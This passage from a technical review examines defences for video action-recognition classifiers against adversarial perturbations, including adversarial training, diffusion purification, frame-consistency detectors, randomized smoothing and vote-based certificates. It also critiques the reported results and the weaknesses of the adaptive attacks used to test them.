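Part of the gain comes from the augmentation, which the multi-step baseline did not have. In an ablation on UCF101 with the 3D ResNet-18, robust accuracy at ε = 16/255 was about 5% with the weak augmentation alone, 20% with single-step training alone, 27% with both, and 32% with the full method. Nobody seems to have tried combining the same augmentation with multi-step training, and that combination might do better.

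Some of the other published figures are hard to believe. On HMDB51, the 3D ResNet-18 with multi-step training scored 15.7% on clean videos but 26.4% under PGD at ε = 10/255. A working attack should not raise accuracy by 11 points, so either the two tests differed or the attack failed. The AutoAttack results have no such reversals. The models were also weak to begin with, so it's unclear how much VFAT-WS would help a stronger, pretrained classifier.

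### Do the trained models resist attacks on a few frames?

A model that resisted every whole-clip perturbation at a given ε would also resist every one-frame perturbation at that ε. No adversarially trained model comes close to this, so sparse attacks are still worth testing separately.

Wang and colleagues tested VFAT-WS against the sparse attack of Wei, Zhu and Su and both versions of Inkawhich and colleagues' frame-by-frame attack. On UCF101, the sparse attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary Video Swin from 59.9% to 5.4%, and the frame-by-frame attack with recomputed gradients reduced it to 20.7%. With VFAT-WS, Video Swin's accuracy was 42.8% under the sparse attack and 36.3% under the recomputed-gradient attack. For the 3D ResNet-18, VFAT-WS raised accuracy from 1.7% to 34.2% under the sparse attack and from 12.5% to 37.8% under the recomputed-gradient attack.

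These are rare results for an attention model under attacks designed to alter few frames. But Wang and colleagues do not report how many frames the attacks altered or how large the changes were, so the results can't be compared with the one-frame attack on I3D.

The trained transformer still lost more accuracy to the frame-by-frame attack (41% of its clean value) than the trained convolutional network, a 3D ResNet-18, did (15%). The attack left the transformer with 36.3% accuracy, slightly below the 37.3% it had under AutoAttack at ε = 16/255. If both tests used the same videos, either the frame-by-frame attack changed some pixels by more than 16 grey levels or AutoAttack missed perturbations that would have worked.

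### Cleaning the clip with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from videos. A defender can use one to purify a clip by adding enough noise to drown the perturbation and then letting the model remove both. The standard way to add noise to a compressed video z₀ is

z_t = √a_t · z₀ + √(1 − a_t) · n

where n is random noise and a_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step t increases. A larger t hides more of the perturbation but also more of the video.

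Jiang and colleagues' defence, VideoPure, runs a diffusion model for only 6 of 50 possible steps. It uses the noise that the model predicts rather than random noise, which makes the original video easier to recover. Used alone, this method also recovers the perturbation, and a non-local network correctly classified only 36.6% of attacked UCF101 videos. When VideoPure instead copied the first frame's predicted noise to every frame, accuracy rose to 94.1%.

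VideoPure then pushes the cleaned video away from the input while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the estimated motion. Finally, it classifies seven intermediate versions of the video and combines the predictions by vote.

The table shows accuracy with VideoPure at ε = 4/255 on about 100 videos per dataset that both models classify correctly without the defence. Temporal translation is the shift-resistant attack described earlier. Here it uses the victim model's own gradients but is not adapted to the defence.

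| Dataset and model | No attack | PGD | Temporal translation | Adaptive PGD, approximate gradients | Adaptive PGD, gradients through the diffusion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, non-local | 96% | 94.1% | 55.4% | 100% | 89.1% |
| UCF101, SlowFast | 98% | 75.2% | 68.3% | 90.1% | 63.4% |
| Kinetics-400, non-local | 91% | 90% | 61% | 98% | 81% |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 93% | 82% | 66% | 91% | 71% |

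The approximate adaptive attack was weaker than plain PGD in every row. An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it, so a good adaptive attack should never do worse than the plain one. In three rows, accuracy under the adaptive attack was at least as high as on clean videos, or within two points of it. At ε = 16/255, the non-local network scored 73.3% on UCF101 under plain PGD and 100% under the adaptive version.

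The problem is how the attack estimates gradients. The attacker purifies the clip, computes the gradient for the purified version, and applies it to the original as if purification had changed nothing. VideoPure's optimisation step makes this approximation poor. Without that step, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 69.3% instead of 100%, while accuracy under plain PGD hardly differed (95.1% against 94.1%). The step therefore seems to mislead the attacker more than it removes perturbations. Jiang and colleagues intended it to make gradients hard to estimate, but such a defence may fail against an attacker who estimates them better.

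The last column supports this concern, because with more accurate gradients the adaptive attack was stronger than plain PGD in all four rows. The lowest accuracy in each row, between 55% and 66%, is a fairer measure of VideoPure than its published averages of 79% to 86%. Even these figures may be too high, because the attacks took only ten steps and none combined temporal translation with the more accurate gradients. AutoAttack left 73.3% accuracy on 30 UCF101 videos, but it also relied on the approximate gradients. VideoPure still did better than the earlier diffusion defences in the comparison, whose lowest scores were between 14% and 54%.

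Jiang and colleagues did not test attacks that perturb only one or a few frames. The first frame would be a natural target, since VideoPure copies the noise it predicts for that frame to all the others. Purification is also slow. A 32-frame clip, which may last about one second, takes 8.5 seconds to purify on a consumer graphics card.

### Detecting the odd frame

A network usually responds similarly to neighbouring frames of a clean video, which also look alike to a person. It may respond differently to a perturbed frame, and a detector can use that difference.

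Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, estimate the motion between an earlier frame and the current one, then move the earlier frame's pixels accordingly to make a pseudo frame. If the model's output for the pseudo frame differs greatly from its output for the real one, the detector reports an attack. For action recognition, it replaces the whole video with pseudo frames and compares the two sets of outputs, P and P̂, by

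½ [KL(P ‖ P̂) + KL(P̂ ‖ P)]

Xiao and colleagues tested their detection method on action recognition, using the sparse attack of Wei, Zhu and Su on a CNN with an LSTM. Across this and three other tasks, they report detecting more than 95% of adversarial frames, in 0.03 to 0.4 seconds.

They also tried an adaptive attack that aims to fool the model on both the real frame and the pseudo frame. The detector adds random noise to the estimated motion, so the attacker averages over 30 draws of it. Detection rates stayed almost the same. When only the current frame is altered, the pseudo frame contains only clean pixels from earlier frames, and the attacker can influence only where those pixels move.

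This protection may be weaker for action recognition. When the detector replaces the whole video, the altered frame supplies the pixels for the next pseudo frame, so a distorted copy of the perturbation appears one frame later. That shift would move the perturbation off a vulnerable frame in I3D, but the perturbation might still work against a recurrent model. The detailed results in Xiao and colleagues' supplement cover segmentation, pose estimation and object detection, but not action recognition.

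*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) uses a simpler test, which labels each frame separately and counts the frames whose label differs from those of both neighbours. If these make up at least 17.5% of the video, the detector reports an attack. If they make up less than 30%, the defence treats the attack as sparse and rebuilds the altered frames from patches of clean ones. On UCF101, rebuilding raised the accuracy of a CNN with an LSTM from 31% to 64% under the sparse attack, and lowered it only from 78% to 76% on clean videos.

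The detection rule would miss an attack on one frame. In a 40-frame video, a single odd frame contributes 2.5%, far below the threshold. It would also miss a run of altered frames that all receive the same wrong label, because a frame inside the run agrees with its neighbours. Jia and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the rule.

### Randomized smoothing

Detectors and purifiers may fail against the next attack. Randomized smoothing avoids this by proving a limit that holds for every attack, known or unknown. It classifies many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, no change with an l2 norm below

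R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. More noise allows a larger radius, but only if the model still recognises the noisy copies.

*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) applied smoothing to a 3D convolutional network that classified about 86% of clean UCF101 videos correctly. The method adds noise to overlapping sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames and combines the predictions by taking their mean or maximum. Both versions certified more videos than standard smoothing, and at larger radii, but the radii were still small.

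Joshi and colleagues describe the losses of accuracy that noise often caused as catastrophic, even though they had trained the network on noisy videos. They suggest that the network's averaging over time may be responsible, or that 3D convolutional networks are hard to train to withstand noise. The second explanation is more plausible, because averaging over independent noise should normally reduce its effect. Transformers kept much more of their accuracy under noise in Schiappa and colleagues' benchmark, so they might work better with smoothing.

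Memory was also an obstacle, so Joshi and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per video, compared with 100,000 for images. The smaller number limits the radius however well the network performs. At their failure probability of 0.001%, even complete agreement among 1,000 copies shows only that p_A is at least 98.9%. R can therefore be at most 2.3 with σ = 1, the largest noise they tested.

An attack at ε = 8/255 on one frame of 112 by 112 pixels can have an l2 norm of

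(8/255) × √(112 × 112 × 3) ≈ 6.1

which is well outside that radius, assuming that σ uses the same 0-to-1 pixel scale. Altering 16 frames at the same ε gives a norm of 24. The l2 norm therefore favours defence against sparse attacks, but not by enough here.

The radii may also be overstated, because Joshi and colleagues do not correct for frames that appear in more than one sub-video. Smooth-Reduce adds independent noise to each sub-video, so a frame that appears in four of them receives four different samples of noise, which partly cancel when the method averages the predictions. The attacker's change does not cancel because it is the same in all four copies. Its norm over the four copies is twice its original norm, so the proven radius for the original video should be half the calculated one.

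### A vote among separate groups of frames

A different guarantee suits sparse attacks better because it limits only the number of altered frames, and each of those can change by any amount. The defender divides the clip into groups that share no frames, classifies each group separately, and takes a vote. Changing k frames can therefore change at most k votes.

Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give it to the runner-up. If they have N_A and N_B votes, the label is safe as long as

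N_A − k > N_B + k, or k < (N_A − N_B)/2

Suppose nine groups vote 7 to 2. Changing any two frames can at worst make the result 5 to 4, so the label cannot change. Changing three could make it 4 to 5. The proof holds for any classifier, including a transformer, as long as no information passes between groups before the vote. Attention or a hidden state shared across groups would let one frame change every vote.

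The guarantee has a price even when the vote is accurate. Suppose each group is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and all wrong votes go to the same label:

| Frames the attacker may change | Correct votes needed, of 9 | Videos with a guaranteed correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98% |
| 1 | 6 | 91% |
| 2 | 7 | 74% |
| 3 | 8 | 44% |
| 4 | 9 | 13% |

Real groups come from the same video and their errors tend to be the same, so these figures are only illustrative. The guarantee gives little protection against Hwang and colleagues' live-video attack, which alters four frames in every 32, and none against an attack on the whole clip.

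No published work appears to use this vote for action recognition, so how much it reduces accuracy in practice is unknown. Similar methods exist for images. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes one that classifies small regions and takes a majority vote. This method gives strong guarantees against patches but needs a lot of computation.

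The closest relative for video is the method of Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, which they tested on emotion recognition from video and audio. It classifies many random samples of the input instead of fixed groups. For frames alone, if each sample contains s of T frames, the chance that it avoids all k altered frames is

q = C(T − k, s) / C(T, s)

where C(T, s) is the number of ways to choose s frames from T. Apart from a small rounding correction, the label is safe if p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q). With samples of 4 frames from 32 and two altered frames, q is 0.76, so the winner must lead by about 48 percentage points. Eight fixed groups of four frames would need a lead of more than 50 points, so the two methods offer similar protection. Fixed groups need only eight classifications, whereas random sampling needs many more to estimate the probabilities.

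Both methods depend on a few frames being enough to identify the action. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tested MMCert's sampling on hateful memes whose meaning depends on the image and text together. The method could not certify any examples when the samples left out part of the input. Something-Something v2 could pose a similar problem, because four neighbouring frames may not show which way an object moves. Groups spread across the clip, such as every ninth frame, would show more of the movement. However, an attacker who altered a short run of consecutive frames would affect more of these groups.
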